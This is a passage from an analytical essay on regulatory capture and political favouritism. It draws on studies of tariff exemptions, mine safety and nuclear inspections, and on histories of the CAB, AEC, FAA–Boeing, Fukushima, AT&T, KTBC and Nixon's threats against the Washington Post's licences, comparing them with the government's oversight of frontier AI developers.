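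The most controversial part of this standard is deciding what the public interest required. In ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter suggests defining it by the aims Congress wrote into statutes, and he treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The statutory test works reasonably well for an agency with a clear mission but is less useful for frontier AI, where officials rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. It also can't detect capture of Congress itself.

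Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi for reading too much into the stability of a rule. Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public supports it or because American institutions make any change difficult.

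Under their definition, a developer that gives in to threats from officials has not captured its regulator, because the industry didn't set out to shape the policy. To show extraction, investigators need other evidence, such as who made the first demand and what the official said would happen if the firm refused.

### Tariff exemptions and merger reviews

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence closest to the American disputes over AI. In 2018 the first Trump administration began taxing Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions product by product. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided each application. Its published criteria included whether the tariff would do severe harm and whether the product was available outside China.

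Fotak and his co-authors examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies. Officials approved 14.6% of them. The study compared each decision with the company's lobbying and its political action committee's donations in the 2016 election cycle. That was two years before the tariffs, so the companies could hardly have made these donations to get exemptions.

An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely amounts vary) in a company's Republican donations was associated with a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval, which would take a typical applicant from 14.6% to about 18.5%. The same increase in Democratic donations was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance, which would take that applicant to about 11.2%. Lobbying was associated with a 2.15-point higher chance. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics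 didn't replace those criteria altogether.

The most important result is the penalty for donating to Democrats. A company that lobbies may explain its case better, but it is hard to see how donating to Democrats could make its application less informative. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents. Their results held when they excluded particular states and industries and when they accounted for the number of jobs at stake.

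Companies in the sample gave Republicans about $2 for every $1 million of assets, or $20,000 for a company with $10 billion in assets. An approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million. This gap suggests that donations were not an ordinary price for approval. Officials may have treated them as a sign of which side a company was on.

The study has several limits. Companies filed 52,747 applications in all, but the study covers only publicly traded companies, and others may have fared differently. Donors differ from other companies in ways that researchers can't fully measure. An exemption also covered every importer of the product, so approving a supporter's application could help an opponent too. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers caution that their findings are "specific to a single administration".

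Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and exemptions in a separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department ran under the same president. An inspector general oversaw that programme, while the one for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. Oversight may explain the different results, although the two programmes also covered different goods and had different officials.

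Influence can also come through Congress. In *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020) found that merger reviews had relatively favourable outcomes when the buyer or target was based in the district of a powerful member of a committee that oversees the antitrust agencies.

Such companies might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked at changes in their political representation that they probably hadn't caused. For example, a committee chairman's sudden death would end a firm's tie to him without changing the firm. An earlier version, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (2017), also describes a check using companies represented by powerful politicians who had no authority over antitrust. If the advantage comes from oversight, these companies shouldn't have it.

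This design gives better evidence of causation than a simple comparison of donors with other companies. It still can't show that a particular approval was wrong, because an agency might have been too strict before a politician intervened. Companies that expect lenient treatment may also propose riskier mergers, in which case approval rates will understate the value of their connections.

### What investors thought a president's friendship was worth

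*Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Raymond Fisman, 2001) studied companies' ties to one ruler, President Suharto of Indonesia. Suharto was in his seventies, and rumours about his health occasionally made the stock market fall. Fisman identified six such episodes between 1995 and 1997 and followed the share prices of 79 companies. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the business groups they belonged to from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections, and companies belonging to Suharto's children scored five.

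In all six episodes, the more dependent companies lost more value. The gap in losses between the top-rated and bottom-rated companies ranged from about 1 to 4 percentage points. It was wider when the rumour was more serious, as judged by the fall in the whole market. For each 1% fall in the market, a company lost an extra 0.28 percentage points for every step up the scale.

Fisman then estimated what would have happened if Suharto had died suddenly. Investment bankers told him that the market would probably fall by 20%. For a fall of that size, his equation gives an extra loss of about 5.8 points per step (0.19 + 0.28 × 20), or 23 points over the four steps from bottom to top. Fisman admits that this goes far beyond his data. The gaps he observed were much smaller, so the 23 points is best read as a rough guess.

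"Estimating the Value of Political Connections" tested whether connected companies react more strongly to any bad news, and found no such pattern in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997 or after large falls in American shares. A more basic limit is that share prices reflect investors' beliefs. They suggest that investors expected the companies to earn less without Suharto, but not whether he had been giving them contracts or protecting them from demands by other officials.

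### Safety inspections

The next two studies matter more for AI, because they ask whether political ties weaken rules that protect people.

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as coal mining, chemicals and construction. Their data cover 1,475 company-years from 2008 to 2013, in which 1,332 workers died. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in its home city, or had held a government post at least as senior.

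Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After accounting for other differences, the estimated death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate elsewhere. The pattern also appeared within the same company when a former official joined or left its management.

Regulators reported fewer major violations at connected companies than at others in years without a death, but the rates were the same in years with one. This suggests that connections protected companies from routine enforcement but not from the response to a death. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces that made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets.

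Fisman and Wang warn that companies don't acquire connections at random. A company might hire a former mayor because it is already planning dangerous work that needs many permits, in which case the danger would have come before the connection. Their count of violations relies on newspaper reports, which over-represent large companies and serious cases. The provinces that adopted promotion rules may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

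Gordon and Hafer (2005) suggest in *Flexing Muscle* that a company spends money on politics partly to show its regulator that it can fight. An agency with limited staff may then inspect the company less, even if it owes the company no favour, because a dispute would be expensive. The model predicts that large donors comply less than small donors but face less monitoring.

They tested this on Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections of 63 privately operated power plants and found strong evidence for it. The evidence was weaker for a second prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending.

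The sample is small and covers one agency. Compliance is also hard to measure at plants that inspectors visit less often, because nobody records the violations they miss. The result still matters for AI because an agency with a few dozen specialists could be reluctant to confront a developer worth a trillion dollars, even if the agency's officials owed the company nothing.

### What a correlation can show about motive

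Donors can win approval more often than other companies even if officials don't favour them. Suppose officials approve 20% of applications for products that are hard to replace and 10% of the rest, regardless of who applies. If 70% of donors' applications are for hard-to-replace products, officials will approve 17% of them (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%). If 30% of other companies' applications are for such products, officials will approve 13% of those companies' applications. This gap of 4 percentage points is about the size of the Republican effect in the tariff study.

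The tariff study includes many controls for industry and product, which reduce this problem. An unmeasured difference could still explain its results, but only if it made Republican donors' applications stronger and Democratic donors' applications weaker, which is possible but not very likely.

Even if political ties cause better treatment, several motives could explain it. The data seldom include the evidence that would help to tell these motives apart.

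| Why a firm with ties does better | Evidence that would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| It paid for a favour | An official changes course after a payment, with no new facts |
| Its lobbyists supplied useful information | Firms that supply the same facts without lobbyists do as well |
| Officials share its outlook | The gap remains where no money or jobs are involved |
| It paid to avoid harm | Threats come before payments, and firms that refuse suffer |
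| The agency wants to avoid a fight | The gap shrinks when the agency gets more staff and political support |

Averages are also little help in judging a single decision. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending there would have been about 930 approvals instead of 1,024. The difference of 94, or about 9% of the approvals, is a net figure because some companies gained approvals and others lost them. The estimate can't identify those companies, so a rejected Democratic donor couldn't use it to prove that officials would have approved its own application under neutral treatment. The *Mt. Healthy* test requires courts to consider the particular case.

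Statistical evidence is more useful for deciding how suspicious to be at the start. The tariff study concerns the same president, so it might reasonably raise someone's initial estimate of the probability that political favour lay behind the treatment of Anthropic. But it should raise that estimate only somewhat, because the officials, the law and the dangers were different.

### Capture in AI policy

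Five frontier developers are too few for the kind of regression that worked for 7,015 tariff applications. Much of the argument about regulatory capture in AI therefore rests on theory and on the judgement of people close to policy.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies fast technical change, regulators' ignorance and concentrated resources as conditions that encourage capture, and all three are present in AI. Officials have to ask for expert advice, and the companies that can provide it have a stake in what they tell officials.

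*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that an AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. This is a fair warning against assuming that only AI companies would try to influence the regulator. But pressures from opposing groups don't necessarily cancel out, and a company can also capture policy by keeping rules weak.

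For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of capture in this field, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. In 15 interviews, they described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems policymakers discussed. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. In seven, experts mentioned the high status of people in the industry, which is one of Kwak's mechanisms.

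These numbers show how often experts mentioned each route, not how much influence companies gained through it. The 17 experts may also share the same assumptions, and they spoke before the administration's confrontations with developers in 2026. The study covers companies' influence on government, so it offers little evidence about government pressure on companies. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it identifies possible capture, but establishing capture would still require evidence that a policy changed and that the companies caused the change.

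Newer work looks at specific routes of influence over regulators. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use "AI safety" as a tool against regulatory oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. In an older statistical study of comments in other industries, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reported in 2006 that American agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that other groups wanted. Businesses may have made better arguments, so this finding does not prove capture either.

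Researchers could apply that method to AI despite the small number of developers, because one proposed rule can attract hundreds of comments. They would need to compare a published draft with a published final version, so they could not study the secret framework for reviewing frontier models this way.

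## Regulators that came to depend on the firms they supervised

A statistical study can show that an agency favours certain firms, but it can rarely show how the favouritism began. Official inquiries and historians are better able to explain this because they read internal documents and question the people involved. Their accounts of three American agencies and one Japanese one describe four ways that regulators became dependent on an industry.

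### The Civil Aeronautics Board and its closed list of airlines

From 1938 to 1978, a federal agency, soon named the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), decided which airlines could fly between American states and controlled their fares. At the start there were 16 "trunk" airlines, the main scheduled carriers, and railways still dominated passenger travel. According to FindLaw, people thought the new industry needed protection and subsidies to develop. The economists Borenstein and Rose note that nearly every other country pursued strong national carriers by owning them, so the American approach was milder.

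The law required the board to promote aviation and to allow competition only as far as the industry's sound development required. In practice the board tried to keep its existing airlines solvent, which was harder if newcomers took their passengers. It admitted no new trunk airline in 40 years. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found in 1975 that the board had approved none of the 79 applications that companies made between 1950 and 1974 to enter scheduled domestic service. By then mergers had reduced the 16 trunk airlines to 11.

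The board had no power over flights that stayed inside one state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it controlled. The subcommittee found that a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while a flight from Chicago to Minneapolis, almost exactly as long but under the board's control, cost about $39. Levine pointed out in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* that the board set its own fare for the Los Angeles–San Francisco flight, which was higher than the California price of $22.50 at the time.

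The California market was partly regulated, though people often call it unregulated. The state already had power over fares and gained control over entry in September 1965 (La Mond 1976). California may also have been a cheap place to run an airline. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Los Angeles–San Francisco fare was still only 75% of the national average for its distance, 12 years after deregulation. If the same ratio had held in the 1970s, free competition would have brought the Chicago fare down to about $25 (19/0.75). On that rough estimate, the board's control accounts for $14 of the $20 gap, and local conditions for the rest.

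The airlines kept little of this money. Since they couldn't compete on price, they added flights and served better meals, and many planes flew half empty. They usually earned less than the board's 12% target return. *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) concluded that regulation had promoted inefficiency and prevented a true mass market in air travel.

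Kennedy's hearings made the California comparison famous, and the economist Alfred Kahn, who became the board's chairman in 1977, began loosening its rules. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, without a disaster to prompt it, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, a state more than 2,000 miles from the mainland, defended the existing system in *Floor Remarks on Airline Reform* (1977), arguing that improvements were possible within it. He was speaking to the pilots' union, whose members had benefited from the system, but his worry about remote places was reasonable, and the 1978 law subsidised flights to small towns. A defender could also say that the board's mistake was bad economics that most experts accepted in 1938. That explains why the policy began, but the opposition of most large airlines to deregulation better explains why it lasted a decade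 or more after the evidence had turned against it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. Giving the AEC both jobs was practical because reactors had been a government secret, and nearly everyone who understood them worked for the AEC or its contractors.

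The AEC therefore knew more than the companies did, whereas regulators usually know less. But it couldn't create a commercial industry unless utilities ordered reactors, and every strict rule gave them a reason not to.

In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers said there wasn't enough information to be sure it would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advice from the public. Unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

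A larger dispute concerned the emergency water meant to cool a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the water failed to reach the core. In 1972 the AEC began long public hearings on its cooling rules, where engineers from its own laboratories testified to their doubts.

The AEC knew that its safety and development jobs conflicted. It put them under separate managers in 1961 and in separate locations in 1963, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1973 it asked Congress to separate them by law. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the act that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January, and another agency took over development. The industry's supporters wanted the split as much as its critics did, because the AEC was no longer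 much use to them once nobody trusted it.

In the AEC's defence, *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) calls writing rules for a novel and dangerous technology a "demanding and uncertain task". No accident at a commercial American reactor killed a member of the public in those years, so the AEC's judgements may have been better than its reputation. Officials with no duty to promote nuclear power would also have had to guess how emergency cooling water would behave. The stronger criticism is that the AEC hid its advisers' doubts, which it would have had no need to do if it had simply been unsure and not also promoting reactors.

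After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude persisted at the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff in the split.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

All American airliners need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For more than 50 years the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' own engineers do part of the checking, and other countries' regulators do the same. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. In 2005 it set up a new system, in which Boeing appoints and manages its own representatives, who deal with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. The FAA made the change so that it could concentrate on new and risky designs.

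The best account of what went wrong is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA office that supervised Boeing had between 42 and 45 employees, about half of them engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, more than 60 for each FAA engineer.

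The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was representing the FAA agreed. (Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS.)

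In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about the test result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated that review too.

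Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The crashes also cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). Weak supervision therefore ended up hurting the company as well.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this "regulatory capture". Delegation alone doesn't prove capture, because a stretched agency might delegate for honest reasons. Better evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in several disputes, including those over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. A Boeing employee also co-chaired the 2012 advisory committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation, though Congress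 had told the FAA to consult industry. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure".

An FAA staff survey supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. In the certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply.

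The FAA's defenders can point to its safety record, as US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the blog View from the Wing, argues that the FAA can't replace Boeing's expertise because it has around 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000. Much of the committee's report is also about what Boeing hid, and a company can deceive a regulator that it hasn't captured.

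All of this supports using Boeing's engineers, but not letting Boeing manage the ones who act for the government. A former engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one, people in his position knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't judge as the FAA would. Some of the warnings about MCAS came from Boeing's representatives and were not passed on outside Boeing.

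A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve individual representatives, required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, and banned companies from interfering with the representatives' work. In 2019, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. It planned to return this work to Boeing in 2023. According to View from the Wing, an inspector general found that the plan had no objective criteria and, for the 787, relied on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

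The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the quality findings were comparable, and the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing from 20 July.

This was a much better test than trusting the company's word, though Boeing knew that everyone was watching. An airworthiness certificate confirms only that a finished plane matches its approved design. No inspection of that kind would have caught MCAS, which failed in 2018, because the flaw was in the design.

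### Japan's nuclear regulators and TEPCO

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

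Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its officials rotated through the ministry's other posts every few years, so the utilities' engineers usually knew more than they did. Some officials later joined the industry, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 the ministry counted 68 who had taken jobs with power companies over about 50 years. That is only one or two a year, but they were often senior, and officials still in office could see that a good career might end with a job at a power company.

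The commission found that regulators asked the utilities what they wanted before making new rules. In the early 1990s a second regulatory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification. Lawsuits also gave both regulators and utilities a reason to avoid tougher rules, because both had told the courts that existing plants were safe and a tougher rule would have suggested otherwise.

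In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of 15.7 metres could hit its Fukushima plant, where the defences were designed for less than 6 metres. It did not give Japan's nuclear safety agency this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami nearly that high hit the plant.

The regulators' best defence is that seismologists disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen there. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state wasn't liable, because the earthquake was so much larger than forecast that a sea wall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped the flood. One judge dissented, reasoning that waterproofing the plant could have prevented the accident. TEPCO's own decisions clearly mattered a great deal, since the Onagawa plant further north had the same regulators and came through safely because a different utility had built it on higher ground.

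Uncertainty is a good excuse for failing to predict the height of a wave, but a poor one for deciding that a plant needn't prepare for a loss of power, whatever the cause, and then asking the plant's owner to justify the decision. In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry and barred its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

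### How far frontier AI is similar

Honest error explains much of what happened in all four cases, especially early on. The regulators' dependence on the firms better explains why officials kept a bad arrangement after the warnings arrived. Some of the conditions behind that dependence also exist in frontier AI.

| | CAB | AEC | FAA and Boeing | Japan | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
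| Officials also expected to help the industry | Yes | Yes | Formally until 1996 | Yes, through the ministry | Yes |
| Firms know more than officials | Partly | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of main firms | 16, later 11 | About four reactor makers | One | Ten operators | Five |
| Outsiders can check the results | Yes, against California | With difficulty | Mostly after a crash | Mostly after an accident | With difficulty |

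The AEC's double mandate is perhaps the closest match. The Commerce Department restricts AI exports for security while trying to keep foreign customers using American technology, and President Trump postponed his order on reviewing models because he wanted to protect America's lead. A government stake in the developers would also give the government a financial interest in them, which the AEC never had in the utilities.

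The delegation of testing to developers is nearly as close a parallel. Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, though the Commerce Department's testing centre also does some. In June, officials worried about a flaw in Fable 5 that Amazon had reported and Anthropic then repaired. It is harder to judge how often people move between regulators and developers, but the small pool of experts makes such moves likely.

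The comparison fails in some important ways. AI has no long-standing regulator. The CAB had 40 years to grow close to its airlines, the AEC had 20 years with its double mandate, and Japan's rules about power loss were almost two decades old when the tsunami struck. The American officials who deal with frontier AI have had only a few months of serious practice, and they were not deferential in June, when they gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply with an order. The history shows what may happen if a review system becomes established, but it doesn't describe the present one.

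AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. Boeing's first 737 was certified in 1967 and the MAX was the twelfth new version, so the FAA had half a century to get to know the aircraft. A frontier developer may release several important models in a year, and the government's voluntary review lasts at most 30 days. Officials' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so they rely more on the companies for explanations. The speed could also protect officials' independence a little, because they have less reason to tie their careers to a developer that may not lead the field next year. Greater reliance seems likely to be the stronger effect, since any leading developer will know more than the government.

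The officials who decide about AI models also depend more on the president than members of the CAB and the AEC did. Those commissioners served fixed terms, so a company that wanted favours had to win over several people whom the president couldn't easily replace. Most of the AI officials serve at the president's pleasure. A developer with a good relationship with the White House may therefore gain protection quickly, without decades of friendly contact with an agency, but it can lose that protection just as quickly.

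## Governments that used oversight to reward or punish firms

The airlines and Japan's power companies grew close to their regulators over years. A president or party leader can change how the state treats a company much faster, sometimes with one telephone call. American officials have used antitrust suits and broadcasting licences in ways that helped friends or hurt critics, and Chinese officials may have done the same with financial rules. Officials in both countries could nearly always give a respectable reason for their actions, so outsiders could seldom prove their motives at the time.

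### AT&T and the Defense Department

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. The department wanted to force AT&T to sell Western Electric, the subsidiary that supplied nearly all its equipment. According to the history site Bunk, AT&T argued that it charged some customers more than cost so that it could charge others less. It said competitors would take the profitable customers and essential services would become more expensive.

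The government depended heavily on AT&T while suing it. In May 1949 President Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and its subsidiary Western Electric later built the Nike anti-aircraft missile. In 1952 the Defense Department asked the Justice Department to delay the case. In July 1953, under President Eisenhower, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told Attorney General Herbert Brownell, in a letter AT&T had helped to draft, that separating Western Electric from AT&T would damage defence work.

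At a West Virginia resort that June, Brownell had already suggested to AT&T's general counsel that the company look for practices it could give up without real harm to its business. The counsel recorded the conversation in a memorandum. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the antitrust division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. History of Computer Communications, an online history, describes private meetings in which Justice Department staff suggested that they might stop trying to separate Western Electric from AT&T. They needed something in return to avoid looking soft on monopolies. A settlement also spared AT&T a court judgment that would have helped private plaintiffs claim triple damages.

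The consent decree of January 1956, a settlement with the force of a court order, let AT&T keep Western Electric. In exchange, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers commercially.

The memorandum and the story behind the letter became public in 1958, when a House subcommittee under the Democrat Emanuel Celler investigated the decree. One volume of the hearings, the House Judiciary Committee's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958), has more than 700 pages on AT&T. The Justice Department refused to open its files, so much of the evidence came from the company. The subcommittee published a scathing report in January 1959.

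The hearings proved that Brownell had looked for a way out of the case and that Wilson had passed on the company's argument as the military's judgement, but not that either man wanted to do AT&T a favour. Brownell may have thought the case weak or believed what the Pentagon told him, and the Pentagon had first asked for a delay under a Democratic president. Wilson may have sincerely worried about missiles and let AT&T write his letter because the company knew more than he did about how Western Electric worked.

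The decree also did some good. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with other companies' comparable patents and compared how much later innovation built on each group. It found that the free licences led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier working paper with the same title (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) put the overall increase at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

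A likely reason for the difference is that AT&T still controlled the market for telephone equipment. A new company could use a Bell patent to make something else, but if it made a better telephone switch, its main potential customer, AT&T, already owned a supplier, Western Electric. The study can't show what would have happened if the government had won and separated the two. But it does show that a settlement's public benefits are poor evidence of why officials agreed to it, since the patent licences would have helped small companies whatever Brownell's motive.

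Some Justice Department staff resented the decree for years. By 1974, according to History of Computer Communications, permanent staff had gained influence at the expense of political appointees, and they saw a chance to win in court what the appointees had conceded in private. The department sued AT&T again that November. In 1981 the Defense Department again asked the Justice Department to drop the case, making much the same security argument that Brownell had heard. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, weighed the argument but refused, and the Bell System broke up in 1984.

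### The Johnson family's station

Broadcasters depend on the state more directly than telephone makers do, because they can't operate without a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In early 1943 the commission let Lady Bird Johnson, the wife of Congressman Lyndon Johnson, buy KTBC, a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas, for $17,500. Later that year it let the station broadcast day and night on a better frequency, and in 1945 it let the station increase its power fivefold. In 1952 it gave the family a permit for the city's only VHF television channel. Most sets at the time couldn't receive the alternative, UHF, without extra equipment. KTBC-TV had no local competitor until 1965.

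Johnson said the business was his wife's and that he had never asked the commission for anything. The *Wall Street Journal* investigated the family's fortune in 1964, 21 years after the purchase. Robert Caro's biography *Means of Ascent* (1990) used interviews and archives to argue that Johnson had been deeply involved in the station. Caro also described why the commissioners might have wanted to please Johnson. A hostile congressman was investigating the FCC in 1943, and Johnson was close to Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, who could help restrain the investigation.

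The licences and dates are on record, but the motive is still an inference. Nobody has published an order from Johnson or a promise from a commissioner, and each decision has an ordinary explanation. The station was losing money, the FCC also improved other stations' frequencies and power, and a national plan gave Austin only one VHF channel. But a commissioner who wanted Johnson's help could see the family's name on the application and didn't need to hear from him, so this kind of favour may never leave better evidence than Caro found.

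The family agreed to sell the television station to Times Mirror in 1972 (Broadcasting, 1972). That September, a different president discussed another owner's television licence.

### Nixon and the *Washington Post*'s licences

On 15 September 1972 a grand jury indicted the men who broke into the Democratic Party's Watergate offices. That afternoon President Nixon complained to his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, and his counsel, John Dean, about the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the break-in, and about one of its lawyers, Edward Bennett Williams. Haldeman said they had "got to ruin" Williams. According to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Comparison of White House and Judiciary Committee Transcripts* (1974), Nixon predicted that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems", and said it had a television station whose licence would have to be renewed. Dean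 mentioned that rival applicants were challenging licences more often. Nixon expected that to be very "active here", and added that "the game has to be played awfully rough".

At that time anyone could apply for a station's licence when it came up for renewal. Florida's television licences were all due for renewal in early 1973. The *Post*'s parent company owned two stations there, WJXT in Jacksonville and WPLG in Miami. Around the new year, three groups applied for WJXT's licence and one applied for WPLG's.

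Broadcasting's *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (1973) identified several challengers as Nixon supporters. George Champion, who owned a third of one Jacksonville group, had been the president's chief fundraiser in Florida. An investor in the Miami group had lent his house to Vice President Spiro Agnew during the Republican convention. Glenn Sedam, a former general counsel of Nixon's re-election committee, had put the organisers of another Jacksonville group in touch with his old law firm. Sedam said the contest was not political, and Nixon's press secretary denied that the White House had encouraged Champion's group.

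Talbot D'Alemberte, a lawyer who defended the stations, thought there was little doubt that the challengers wanted to punish the *Post*. *A Rememberance of Courage* (D'Alemberte, 2002) points out that Florida had about 30 television stations, and the challengers went after only these two, which were better managed than most. If they had picked two stations at random, the chance of picking this pair would have been about 1 in 435 (30 × 29 / 2). Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but this doesn't show who chose the targets or why.

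The challengers had their own reasons. Edward Ball, the financier behind Champion's group, had fought a corporate income tax that WJXT supported. Fitzhugh Powell, who led another group, had worked for George Wallace's presidential campaign, not Nixon's, and had accused the station of slanting the news. The third Jacksonville group consisted of local businessmen with no reported tie to the president. The head of the Miami group had already taken part in a challenge to the Miami station in 1969, three years before Watergate.

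The administration was also preparing a bill that would have protected existing licence holders from just this kind of challenge, and Broadcasting noted the irony. This is weak evidence against a coordinated plan. However, Clay Whitehead, the White House official who announced the bill, used the same speech to attack network news and tell local stations to take more responsibility for it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ideological plugola and media bias* reports that some broadcasters saw the speech as another attempt to strong-arm the networks. A station owner could reasonably conclude that the administration was offering safer licences to those who kept the networks in line.

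The public learned what Nixon himself had said only in 1974. In January, the White House gave prosecutors a transcript that included his remarks. The version it published on 30 April left them out, with a note that the rest of the conversation was unrelated to Watergate. Broadcasting's *Tapes show Nixon out to get Post-Newsweek licenses* (1974) recounts that the House Judiciary Committee played the tape in May while it considered impeachment, and that the *Post* then reported the remarks, 20 months after Nixon made them. Archivists' logs of other tapes suggest that the subject came up more than once. The Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes* lists television licences, the *Post* and "post-election plans" among the topics of a memorandum that Nixon dictated in August 1972. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 359, Conversation 15 (359-015)* reproduces a log with a heading on the licence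 of the *Post*'s Washington radio station. Both entries are only headings and don't include Nixon's words.

The tape proves that Nixon wanted the *Post* to have trouble with its licences, but not that he or his staff asked anyone to apply for them. The White House may not have needed to ask, since Nixon's supporters knew whom he disliked and the law let any of them file a challenge.

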